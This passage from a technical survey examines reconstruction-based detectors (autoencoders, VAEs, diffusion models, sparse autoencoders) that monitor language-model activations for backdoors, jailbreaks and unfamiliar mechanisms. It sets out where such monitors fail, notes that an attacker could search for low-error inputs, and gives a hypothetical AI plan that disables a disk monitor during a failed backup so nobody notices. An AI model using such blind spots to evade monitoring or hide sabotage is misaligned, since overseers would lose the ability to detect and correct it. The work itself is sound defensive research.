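Here $q(z|h)$ is the encoder's distribution, and the KL divergence measures how far it is from the prior. We can get at least three anomaly scores from this model.

The simplest score is the squared error, as with an ordinary autoencoder. The detector decodes the mean latents and measures the squared distance between the result and the original activation.

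An and Cho use the first term of the bound, which they call the reconstruction probability. The detector draws several values of $z$, computes how likely the decoder makes the original input for each, and averages. A low value indicates an anomaly. If the decoder outputs a mean $\hat{h}_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate, then

$$-\log p(h|z) = \sum_j \left[\frac{(h_j-\hat{h}_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} + \ln \sigma_j\right] + \text{constant}$$

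If every $\sigma_j$ has the same fixed value, this ranks inputs by their squared error, averaged over the draws. If the decoder outputs each $\sigma_j$, an error of a given size counts a hundred times as much where $\sigma_j$ is 0.1 as where it is 1. This weighting resembles the one in the Mahalanobis distance and eases the PCA residual's problem of treating all leftover deviations alike.

The name "reconstruction probability" is misleading for activations. Because activations are continuous, the score is a probability density, which can exceed one and changes with the units of measurement. An and Cho's argument that thresholds are easier to choose because "a 1% probability is always a 1% for any data" therefore doesn't apply. Their definition is also ambiguous, because they average the logarithms of the densities in the text but the densities themselves in the algorithm, and the two averages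 can rank inputs differently.

The third option is the full bound with its sign reversed, which adds the KL divergence to the score. For a standard normal prior,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(m_i^2 + s_i^2 - 1 - \ln s_i^2\right)$$

With a single latent and $s = 0.1$, this is about 1.9 for $m = 0.5$ and about 19.8 for $m = 6$. An activation with extreme latents therefore gets a high score even if the decoder reconstructs it perfectly. Neither the squared error nor the reconstruction probability has this property.

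Papers often report results for a "VAE" without saying which of these scores they computed. For example, Keenan and colleagues use a VAE as a baseline for detecting backdoors in language models. They cite An and Cho and list 32 latents, a KL weight of 1 and 100 training epochs, but they don't include the score in that list.

### Near-copying

All these detectors rely on the assumption that a model trained on normal data will reconstruct abnormal data badly. The training loss doesn't enforce this because it is computed only on trusted activations. An autoencoder can reconstruct other activations accurately too without increasing its loss.

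The assumption fails most simply when the bottleneck is too wide. If there are as many latents as coordinates, the autoencoder can copy its input, and every anomaly then has an error of zero. A somewhat narrower bottleneck can come close to copying. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on a single MNIST digit and treated the other nine digits as anomalies. With the digit 2 as normal, the AUROC of the reconstruction error was 0.900 with 4 latents, 0.738 with 32, and 0.652 with 798, the most they tried. With the digit 1 as normal, the AUROC was at least 0.998 at every width. The error on trusted data is little help in choosing the width, because it usually keeps falling as the bottleneck widens.

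Random corruption can prevent copying without narrowing the bottleneck. Guo and colleagues use dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the bottleneck to zero during training, so the decoder has to fill in the missing information from patterns it has learned. *SwinAD* (2026), another detector for industrial defects, uses dropout for the same reason. Without dropout, the decoder tends to copy the encoder's features and reconstructs normal and anomalous samples equally well.

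Guo and colleagues also point out that variety in the normal data makes the problem worse, because a decoder that has to reconstruct many kinds of object may learn to reconstruct unseen anomalies too. This is a worry for language models, whose trusted sets may include code, conversation and arithmetic.

### Extrapolating along the learned surface

A narrow bottleneck stops an autoencoder from copying everything, but it can still reconstruct points far from the trusted data. Take trusted activations that lie close to the diagonal between (1, 1) and (4, 4), and an autoencoder with a single latent:

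$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \qquad \hat{h} = \left(\tfrac{z}{2}, \tfrac{z}{2}\right)$$

The autoencoder encodes an ordinary trusted activation such as (2.1, 1.9) as $z = 4$ and reconstructs it as (2, 2), with an error of 0.02. The point (100, 100) is far outside the range of the data, but the autoencoder encodes it as $z = 200$ and reconstructs it exactly, so the detector ranks it as more normal than the trusted activation.

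Bouman and Heskes trace this to how ReLU networks behave beyond their training data. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. Past the edge of the data, the ReLUs may stop switching on or off as the input moves further out, and the network then acts as a linear function. Like PCA, it can then reconstruct points in its subspace even when they are far from the training data. Sigmoid functions, which level off at both ends, reduce this problem, but they can produce low errors in the gap between two clusters of trusted data.

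To check whether this happens with real images, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with two latents on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched the latent space for points with low error and decoded one that lay outside the region occupied by the training images. The decoded image looked like none of the three digits, but its reconstruction error was only 0.014, compared with a minimum of 8.47 for normal images. In a second autoencoder, trained on the digits 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for normal images. Near-copying can't explain these results, because two latents are far too few for it.

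Bouman and Heskes searched for these failures deliberately, so we can't tell from their results how often a naturally occurring anomaly would fall in a region of low error, but an attacker could run the same search. The failures also varied with the random seed and the choice of digits, and regions of low error sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. An autoencoder that detects a few known anomalies may therefore still miss others. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for these failures before relying on a detector, using gradient-based optimisation when there are too many latents to check on a grid.

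### Adding a distance in the compressed space

Denouden and colleagues had proposed a remedy for extrapolation in 2018. With an autoencoder trained on the digit 0, they found images of other digits with lower reconstruction errors than at least 48% of the normal test images. They suspected that such images lay near the learned surface but far from the part of it that the training data occupied. To catch them, they added the Mahalanobis distance $D_M$ between an input's latents and the mean latents of the training data:

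$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha\, D_M(f(x)) + \beta\, \ell(x)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the reconstruction loss, measured with cross-entropy instead of squared error. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put the two terms on the same scale, using each term's standard deviation on held-out normal images. The score has the same structure as the distance in probabilistic PCA, with one term for position within the surface and another for distance from it. The full VAE bound has a similar structure.

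These are some of the AUROCs:

| Normal digit | Latents | Reconstruction loss alone | With the Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 2 | 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.770 | 0.912 |

The combined score's largest gains overstate its advantage, because they come from bottlenecks too wide for the reconstruction loss to work well alone. For the digit 2, the best AUROC at any width was 0.900 for the loss alone and 0.938 for the combined score. When Denouden and colleagues compared the two at the width that suited the loss best, the combined score still did better for eight of the ten digits.

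With 798 latents, adding the distance made the AUROC worse for six of the ten digits. This may be because a covariance matrix of that size is hard to estimate from the few thousand training images of each digit. Bouman and Heskes object that a distance in the compressed space wouldn't catch some of the anomalies they constructed, because those anomalies had latents close to those of normal images.

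### How an AUROC can fall below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means the anomalies tend to have lower scores than the normal inputs. For a reconstruction-error detector, this happens when the anomalies are easier to reconstruct. Suppose three normal inputs have errors of 4, 6 and 9, and two anomalies have errors of 1 and 5. Of the six pairs of one anomaly and one normal input, the anomaly has the higher error in only one (5 against 4), so the AUROC is 1/6, or about 0.17.

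An and Cho's results contain a clear case:

| Digit left out of training | PCA | Autoencoder | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.135 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.798 | 0.874 | 0.921 |
| 7 | 0.512 | 0.508 | 0.596 |
| 9 | 0.410 | 0.548 | 0.545 |

The PCA and autoencoder columns use reconstruction error as the score, and the VAE column uses reconstruction probability. When the digit 1 was the anomaly, all three methods scored it as more normal than the digits they had trained on. An and Cho attribute this to the 1 being little more than a vertical stroke, which the models had learned to draw from digits such as 4, 7 and 9. The 1s were also simpler than the normal images.

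An anomaly can also have a low reconstruction error because its activation has a small norm. In a ReLU autoencoder with no bias terms, halving an activation also halves its reconstruction, so the squared error falls to a quarter. Bouman and Heskes report that *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) attributes the good reconstruction of unfamiliar inputs to their smaller activations. Zhou uses a normalised distance as part of the remedy, much as scaling activations to length one made the PCA residual effective on ImageNet.

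Reversing the score would raise the autoencoder's 0.135 for the digit 1 to 0.865, but it would also lower the 0.874 for the digit 2 to 0.126. Without examples of the anomaly, we can't know whether high or low error indicates it. Flagging both unusually low and unusually high errors would catch some of the 1s, but would also cause false alarms on the simplest normal inputs.

AUROC can also be low because the normal test inputs are harder or more varied than the trusted set, which may raise their errors above those of the anomalies. Sometimes the cause is a score with the wrong sign. Anomalies should have a high reconstruction error but a low reconstruction probability, and one sentence in An and Cho's paper has this backwards, although their algorithm is correct.

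A backdoor could plausibly produce simple activations. If a model gives the same reply whenever the trigger appears, its activations may vary less than they do during normal use. How easily the autoencoder can reconstruct them still depends on whether they lie near the surface it learned from trusted inputs.

### Reconstruction by removing noise

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, can also reconstruct an input. The detector usually adds noise to the input, has the model remove it, and compares the result with the original. The noise plays the same role as an autoencoder's bottleneck, because it destroys detail that the model has to fill in from its training. *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025), a survey, explains that these methods assume the model will produce a "normal" version of an anomalous input, and use the difference between the two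 as the anomaly score.

Zhang found that much of an anomaly can remain after reconstruction. The study's main detector starts from the photograph, without adding noise, and cleans it up over several steps. Zhang pasted artificial defects into 395 normal images and measured how much of each defect remained. The median share was 0.338 after one step and 0.583 after five. For real defects, it rose from 0.592 to 0.790.

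Each step mixes the model's cleaned-up prediction with the current state. If the current state contains a share $a$ of the anomaly and the prediction contains a share $\ell$, the next state contains

$$a_{\text{next}} = \rho\, a + (1-\rho)\,\ell$$

where $\rho$ is the new noise level divided by the old one. Even a prediction with no trace of the anomaly leaves half of it in the next state if the noise level halves. Mixing alone doesn't explain why more steps leave more of the defect, though. If the model never kept a larger fraction of the anomaly than it did at the first step, extra steps would leave less of it. Instead, the fraction rises as the noise level falls. In the five-step version, the model kept 34% of the anomaly present at the first step and 95% at the last, where it was close to copying its input. Zhang attributes 79% of the growth between one step and five to a mismatch with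 training: after the first step, the model works on its own partly cleaned versions of the image, which differ from what it trained on. In GLAD, another diffusion detector, the surviving share was smaller and barely grew, from 0.203 after one step to 0.227 after 25.

Using fewer steps removes more of the anomaly but also more of the normal detail, and the missing detail adds to the error. With one step instead of five, the average precision of Zhang's method at locating defects rose by 3.1 points on images of metal grids and fell by 21.8 points on carpets, whose fine texture is hard to reconstruct.

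In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion residual-stream activations from ordinary web text. To reconstruct an activation, they mixed it in equal parts with noise and removed the noise in twenty steps. When they put the reconstructions back into Meta's Llama 8B, its prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. These figures measure the effect on the model's predictions, not the distance between an activation and its reconstruction.

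Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, but they did not test this. Their diffusion model also worked on a version of Llama 8B trained to follow instructions, although it was not trained on that version's activations. Prediction loss rose by only 0.086. This generalization is useful for editing activations, but it might also let the diffusion model reconstruct the activations of a backdoored network.

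## Sparse autoencoders: what the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has more latents than the activation has coordinates, often several times more. Such a wide autoencoder could copy its input, so the SAE allows only a few latents to be active at once. Researchers developed SAEs to interpret language models, because a latent often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An anomaly detector can use an SAE's reconstruction error or its latents alone.

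### A sparse sum plus an error

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models and give the standard equations for the encoder, which computes the latents $z$, and the decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the basic version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU and training minimises

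$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The second term penalises active latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The top-k variant drops this penalty because its $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so training minimises only the squared error. He et al. mainly use a third variant, JumpReLU, which sets each latent to zero below a learned threshold. Unlike in the top-k variant, the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

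Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. Any activation is therefore a sparse sum of latent directions plus an error vector $e(h)$:

$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i\,:\,z_i>0} z_i d_i + e(h)$$

The reconstruction error is the squared length of $e(h)$. Some of the SAEs in Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, reconstruct activations with 4,096 coordinates using 16,384 latents, of which about 100 are active at a time.

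PCA reconstructs every activation from the same few directions, whereas an SAE can use a different set for each one. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the SAE has one latent along each axis, each representing a concept, and keeps only the larger ($k = 1$). It reconstructs trusted activations such as (5, 0) and (0, 3) perfectly. PCA could not do this with one direction, and with two it would reconstruct every possible activation perfectly. The SAE reconstructs (3, 4), which combines the two concepts, as (0, 4), with a squared error of 9.

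However, the SAE would have no error on (500, 0) or, with $k = 2$, on (3, 4). Like the PCA residual, its error therefore does not detect familiar concepts at extreme strengths. It detects an unfamiliar combination only if the combination needs more latents than the SAE can activate.

### What the error contains

For anomaly detection, the most useful part of the error comes from concepts that have no latent. Suppose a new concept adds 3 units to the activation along a direction perpendicular to every latent's direction. This adds 9 to the squared error. But with four times as many latents as coordinates, some latent will probably point in a similar direction. If the cosine similarity is 0.8, that latent can account for 64% of the squared length, which leaves a squared error of 3.24. The new concept then shows up partly as error and partly as activity in a latent that normally means something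 else.

Some of the error comes from shrunken coefficients. If a concept is present at strength $a$ and a single latent represents it, the basic loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The latent is too small by $\lambda/2$, however familiar the concept is. With $\lambda = 1$ and 100 active latents in perpendicular directions, shrinkage alone produces a squared error of 25. An input with many ordinary concepts can therefore have a larger error than an input with one strange concept.

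The top-k and JumpReLU variants reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, were about 10% shorter than the original activations.

Dense structure, meaning information present in a large share of tokens, is also hard for a sparse code to represent. Many SAEs have latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and researchers suspected that these were artefacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents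 did not have this effect, so the density comes from the model's activations.

Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context. Others affect how uncertain the model is about the next token, or promote words that begin with a particular letter. Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent can't be negative and it takes two to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Any dense structure that the active latents don't capture adds to the reconstruction error on ordinary inputs, which can hide the error caused by a missing concept.

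The rest is harder to identify. Engels and colleagues call the whole unexplained part "dark matter". The best linear map from the activation to the error vector explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider SAEs with the same sparsity had less linearly predictable error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. They infer that concepts an SAE has not yet learned lie mostly in the linearly predictable part.

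They tested this by training new SAEs on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error had slightly less interpretable latents and left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on linear error. These differences are small but in the expected direction. The nonlinear error could be noise or structure that no sum of fixed directions can capture. Poor choice of latents by the encoder explains little of it, because a slower, more accurate method of choosing them hardly reduced the error.

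### Why the size of the error can mislead

An activation of length 10 with an error vector of length 3 has $9/100 = 9\%$ of its squared length unexplained. An activation of length 30 with an error vector of length 6 has only $36/900 = 4\%$ unexplained, although its squared error is four times as large. The second activation therefore ranks above the first by raw error but below it by relative error. He et al. evaluate their SAEs with a relative measure, the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of always predicting the average activation.

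A threshold on raw error also doesn't carry over from one model to another. Typical activation sizes differed by a factor of up to about 34 across the six models that Chen and colleagues studied, or more than 1,000 in squared error.

Error also depends on what kind of ordinary text the model is processing, so adjusting for the activation's norm is not enough. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation could usually predict 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared error, while the norm alone was a much worse predictor. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Tokens near the start of a text are easier to reconstruct, so Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text. A detector that uses the last token of each prompt may therefore score longer prompts higher just because they are longer. One possible correction is to predict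 each error from the activation, using a linear function fitted on trusted inputs, and to score only the error above that prediction.

A large error also doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the model's output. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, and Gurnee called the errors "pathological". Engels and colleagues recount that the gap disappeared in later experiments with a fairer comparison, in which the change pointed along the difference between two real activations. Random changes were an unusually mild baseline because they mostly fall in directions that have little effect on the model's output.

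SAE errors therefore no longer look uniquely harmful, but Gurnee's comparison still shows that two errors of equal length can affect the output very differently. He and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Qwen3. Allowing more active latents barely changed the fraction of variance explained but generally brought the model's predictions closer to normal when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

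### Three scores from one autoencoder

A detector can use an SAE to compute at least three anomaly scores:

- **Reconstruction error** measures the part of the activation that the latents don't explain.
- **New-latent activity** measures how strongly an input activates latents that were never active on the trusted set.
- **Latent distance** compares the whole vector of latents with typical trusted vectors.

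Suppose activations have four coordinates, and the SAE has three latents that exactly reproduce the first three coordinates. Trusted activations average (4, 2, 0, 0), and the third latent is never active on the trusted set.

| Activation | Reconstruction error | New-latent activity | Squared latent distance from the trusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0, 3) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 2, 3, 0) | 0 | 3 | 9 |
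| (12, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 68 |

An activation can be anomalous because it contains something the SAE has no latent for, a concept that has a latent but is absent from the trusted set, or familiar concepts in unusual amounts. Only reconstruction error detects the first kind of anomaly, and it misses the other two. Success with one score is therefore no evidence that another would work.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine reconstruction error with a softer version of new-latent activity. Their "energy score" is

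$$F(h) = \frac{\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

where $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data and $p_i$ is the fraction of that data on which latent $i$ is active. A latent active on one token in a thousand has a weight of 6.9, one active on a tenth of tokens has a weight of 2.2, and one active on half of them has a weight of zero. A latent that is never active would have an infinite weight, so in practice $p_i$ needs a lower limit.

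To guarantee unfamiliar inputs, Suresh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on simple children's stories without typos, trained SAEs on its activations, and then misspelled some of the words. The energy score's AUROC was 0.815 with typos in 20% of words and 0.999 with typos in 80%, compared with 0.762 and 0.982 for the Mahalanobis distance. These results favour the combined energy score, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the reconstruction error.

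When every word contained a typo, the SAE also used nearly 30% more latents to reconstruct the model's activations. Suresh and colleagues tested only SAEs trained with the basic penalty. The number of active latents can't serve as a warning sign in a top-k SAE, because it is fixed.

They also looked at jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Successful jailbreaks of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B activated an average of 10.2 latents from a list of 100, compared with 5.3 for failed ones. That gap is weak evidence because the list contained the latents most correlated with success. A detector that used only the number of extra active latents classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly. These results also concern latents rather than reconstruction error, as do experiments with SAE latents on quirky models. Some researchers studying backdoors instead train SAEs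 on the differences between two models.

### Whether sparsity helps

In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant objected that SAEs are a poor basis for anomaly detection because an SAE learns its latents from a dataset, and so can have a latent for an anomaly only if the anomaly was in that dataset. A possible answer is that a missing latent should be detectable, because the SAE would reconstruct the anomalous activation unusually badly.

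Another participant accepted this but doubted that it was a reason to use an SAE. If the detector uses the latents only to compute a reconstruction, any limit on the autoencoder's capacity should work, and an ordinary autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck may be easier to train. The main practical advantage of an SAE would be that somebody may already have trained one for interpretability research.

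The original objector replied that a narrow autoencoder discards whatever lies off a low-dimensional surface, while an SAE discards whatever a few latents can't express. Which of these is the better warning sign depends on how the monitored network organises its activations and on what counts as an anomaly.

In the two-coordinate example, the SAE reconstructs both axes but not their combination, which linear PCA can't do. A nonlinear autoencoder with a single latent could do the same by using positive values for one axis and negative values for the other. Sparsity would be an advantage if the network builds its activations from many concepts but uses only a few at a time, because a narrow autoencoder would need a complicated curved surface to imitate that. Settling this would require comparing SAE error with the error of a well-tuned ordinary autoencoder on the same activations, which Chen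 and colleagues' main comparison doesn't do.

The training data matters at least as much. An SAE trained on broad text has latents for many concepts that the trusted set lacks. If an anomaly involves one of these concepts, the SAE may reconstruct it well, and the anomaly will then appear as new-latent activity instead of error. An SAE trained only on the trusted set has no latent for that concept, so the anomaly is more likely to increase the error. Reconstruction error is therefore a more natural score for an SAE trained on trusted data, while new-latent activity is more natural for one trained on broad data.

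Training an SAE on the trusted set is difficult because fitting thousands of latents takes a lot of data. Suresh and colleagues trained the SAEs for their small model on 650 million tokens, whereas a trusted set may contain only a few hundred prompts. Chen and colleagues tried refitting their SAE on each small group of similar safe activations, but the error on held-out safe data rose and the latents became less sparse, so they allowed only small adjustments. An SAE trained on broad data avoids this problem, and public ones exist for several model families, but its error will also be high on harmless concepts that were too rare in its training data to get a latent.

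A third option from the same discussion is to train the SAE on both trusted and untrusted inputs, then use the trusted inputs to establish which latents are normal. Because it trains on both, the SAE may learn a latent for the anomaly, which answers the original objection. This requires the offline setting, and the anomaly must be common enough for the SAE to learn.

### SAID: latents without the decoder

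In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) introduced SAID, a detector for image classifiers that doesn't use reconstruction error. They train a top-k SAE on the trusted images' activations at each of four layers, then discard the decoder, which is needed only for training.

SAID then encodes all the training images and stores the mean latent vector $\mu_{c,l}$ for each class $c$ at each layer $l$. For a new image, it takes the class $\hat{c}$ that the classifier predicts and computes the cosine similarity between the image's latents and that class's mean, averaged over the set of layers $L$:

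$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat{c},l}\rVert}$$

A low similarity indicates an anomaly. An image that activates the usual latents for its predicted class in the usual proportions has a high similarity, even if the SAE would reconstruct its activation badly.

Karmacharya and colleagues used ImageNet as the trusted data and tested SAID on a vision transformer and on ResNet-50. In their main test, the outliers showed things outside ImageNet's classes. The average AUROCs over eight outlier collections were:

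| Detector | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SAID | 0.924 | 0.896 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.894 | 0.740 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.890 | 0.856 |
| ViM | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.872 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the overall mean from the distance to the nearest class. ViM combines the PCA residual with the classifier's output. On ResNet-50, SAID leads ViM by only 0.003. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, SAID missed slightly more outliers than ViM (30.5% against 29.3%).

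On the vision transformer, most of SAID's lead comes from outliers that look very different from ImageNet photographs. On the collections of textures, handwritten digits, clothing and medical images, SAID's AUROC averages 0.976, compared with 0.923 for the Mahalanobis distance. On the other four collections, of more ordinary photographs, SAID averages 0.873 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.865.

Some of the improvement also comes from using several layers. Adding earlier layers to the final one raised SAID's AUROC on every outlier collection, but it helped the nearest-neighbour detector even more in relative terms. The comparison in the table therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of using an SAE. Corrupted photographs and textures were easiest to detect at early layers, where the network represents simpler visual features.

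Sparsity itself may contribute little to detection. Detection improved as Karmacharya and colleagues allowed more active latents, until it levelled off at around 448. In the later layers of the vision transformer, they used 384 active latents out of 2,048, or 19%, compared with less than 1% in the language-model SAEs described above. Increasing the total number of latents beyond 1,024 made little difference. Cosine similarity worked better overall than the other distance measures they tried, perhaps because which latents are active matters more than how strongly they activate.

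An advantage of latents is that people can inspect them. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each latent from the images that activated it most strongly, then judge whether the labels of an image's most active latents fitted the image. The labels fitted normal images more often than outliers, especially at later layers. Reconstruction error can't be explained this way, because the error vector has no labelled parts. All of SAID's results are on images, and training a separate SAE for each layer takes a lot of compute.

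### Scoring the error itself

Chen and colleagues do use an SAE's reconstruction error as the anomaly score, although they modify the SAE first. They trained it on about 206,000 activations from safe responses, taking the last token of each response, and grouped the safe activations into 100 clusters with similar latents. For each cluster they then learned a mask $m_c$, which lists the latents that the reconstruction may use. For four of their six models they also made small adjustments to the encoder and decoder in each cluster. To score a new activation, the detector finds the nearest cluster and computes

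$$s(h) = \lVert h - D_c(m_c \odot E_c(h))\rVert$$

where $E_c$ and $D_c$ are the cluster's encoder and decoder, and $\odot$ means that the mask sets all other latents to zero. The mask makes the error more sensitive to unfamiliar combinations. If a latent is normal in computer code but not in conversation, the detector can't use it to reconstruct an activation from a conversation.

The unsafe test inputs covered harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreak attacks. Averaged over these three categories, the AUROCs were:

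| Model | Masked SAE error | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.919 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794 | 0.756 |

Over the five larger models, the SAE error scored an average of 0.909 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.893, but nearly all of that difference comes from GPT-oss. The SAE error had a clearer advantage at a strict threshold where 5% of safe inputs raised false alarms. It caught an average of 62% of unsafe inputs on these models, compared with 48% for the Mahalanobis distance. Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe examples, so a detector tuned without them might do worse.

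On average, the SAE error did only slightly better than two simpler methods. The first, latent distance, measures how far an activation's latents are from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the latents that are most often active on safe data. It averaged 0.904. The second, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the raw activations without an SAE, averaged 0.903.

The SAE error did much worse when the normal test inputs included harmless material that was not in the safe training data. When Chen and colleagues added everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help, the AUROC fell to between 0.308 and 0.476 across the six models, because much of this material had larger errors than the unsafe inputs.

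Chen and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 2% of the unsafe inputs and 2% of the new harmless ones. This raised the AUROC to between 0.978 and 0.992. The correction works because the unsafe and new harmless inputs mostly fall in different clusters, so the detector can lower scores in mostly harmless clusters and raise them in mostly unsafe ones. It would also lower the score of a new kind of attack whose activations fell in a mostly harmless cluster.

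## Unfamiliar mechanism or unfamiliar content?

Chen and colleagues' detector gave larger reconstruction errors to many everyday sentence-completion questions than to the jailbreaks and harmful requests it was meant to catch. The models had probably done nothing odd with those questions, which were just unlike the detector's training data. For reconstruction error to work as a test of mechanism, a high error should mean an unfamiliar mechanism and a low error a normal one. Reading the error in both directions takes four premises:

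1. Normal mechanisms leave activations that the detector has learned to rebuild.
2. An unfamiliar mechanism leaves activations outside that set.
3. Little else does.
4. The detector does not generalise to rebuilding the activations outside that set.

Inferring an unfamiliar mechanism from a high error uses only premises 1 and 3. Premises 2 and 4 support the inference from a low error to a normal mechanism. If premises 2 and 4 hold but premise 3 fails, the detector catches every anomaly, but many of its alarms are false.

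Premise 1 is the easiest to check, because anyone with a trusted set can hold out part of it and measure the error. That error will not be zero. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, lists four obstacles to recovering a model's features with an SAE: how the model represents them, how the SAE allocates its few active latents, gaps in the training data, and inaccurate encoding. Only the gaps in the training data relate to novelty. Engels and colleagues found that the error varies predictably from one ordinary token to the next. This variation affects the ranking, which depends only on differences between inputs, whereas a constant error would not.

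### Four kinds of input

ARC points out that content and mechanism can vary separately. Suppose a company uses an AI model to plan server maintenance, and the trusted set consists of ordinary requests in English.

| | Familiar mechanism | Unfamiliar mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar content** | An English request to restart the mail server. It should pass, and its error is low. | A plan that restarts the disk monitor just as a backup fails, so that nobody notices. It should raise an alarm, but its error may be low. |
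| **Unfamiliar content** | The same mail-server request in Finnish. It should pass, but its error may be high. | A request with a strange string that triggers a backdoor. It should raise an alarm, and its error is probably high. |

Whether the Finnish request uses a familiar mechanism may depend on the layer. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took reading-comprehension questions that Google's Gemma 3 4B answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They copied the last token's activation from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. Accuracy was 22% when they copied at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Activations from a different question never did better than about 26%, which is close to guessing among four options. By layer 17, the model holds the answer in a form that works across languages, which suggests a shared mechanism.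 But when translating, the model settled on a particular non-English language only around layer 24. A detector at that layer might respond to processing specific to Finnish, and it isn't obvious whether to call that content or mechanism.

The backup plan is the more dangerous case. Backups, monitors, restarts and schedules all appear in the trusted set, and only the purpose of the plan is new. In the closest experiment, Keenan and colleagues triggered a backdoor with a software engineer's biography, which is ordinary text. Their VAE detector had an AUROC of 0.454 on this backdoor, slightly worse than guessing.

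A strange trigger string is easier to detect, but detecting it is weaker evidence that the detector responds to an unfamiliar mechanism. If all the normal test inputs are plain English, a detector that responds only to strange strings will get a perfect AUROC.

### The same values from different computations

Different mechanisms can produce the same activation. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream starts at 0. On trusted inputs, layer 5 adds 3 and layer 6 adds 4. On an anomalous input, layer 5 adds nothing and layer 6 adds 7. The coordinate is 7 after layer 6 in both cases. If the other coordinates match too, no detector that reads only the activation after layer 6 can distinguish the two cases.

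The best reply is that different computations usually leave different intermediate values. Here the coordinate after layer 5 is 3 in the normal case and 0 in the anomalous one, so a detector at layer 5 could tell them apart. ARC describes a similar case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Two sensors report whether particular cells are alive. In the training data, both sensors fire, 200 steps apart, because a single glider (a small pattern that moves diagonally) travels from one to the other. In the anomalous case, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors with the same timing, so the cells between the sensors differ from the normal case even though the readings are identical.

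The reply is hard to reject in the extreme case where a detector reads every intermediate value. If two inputs produced all the same intermediate values in a network with fixed weights, it would be strange to say that the computations differed. Real detectors use far less information, because they usually read one token at a few layers and then reduce each activation to a single number.

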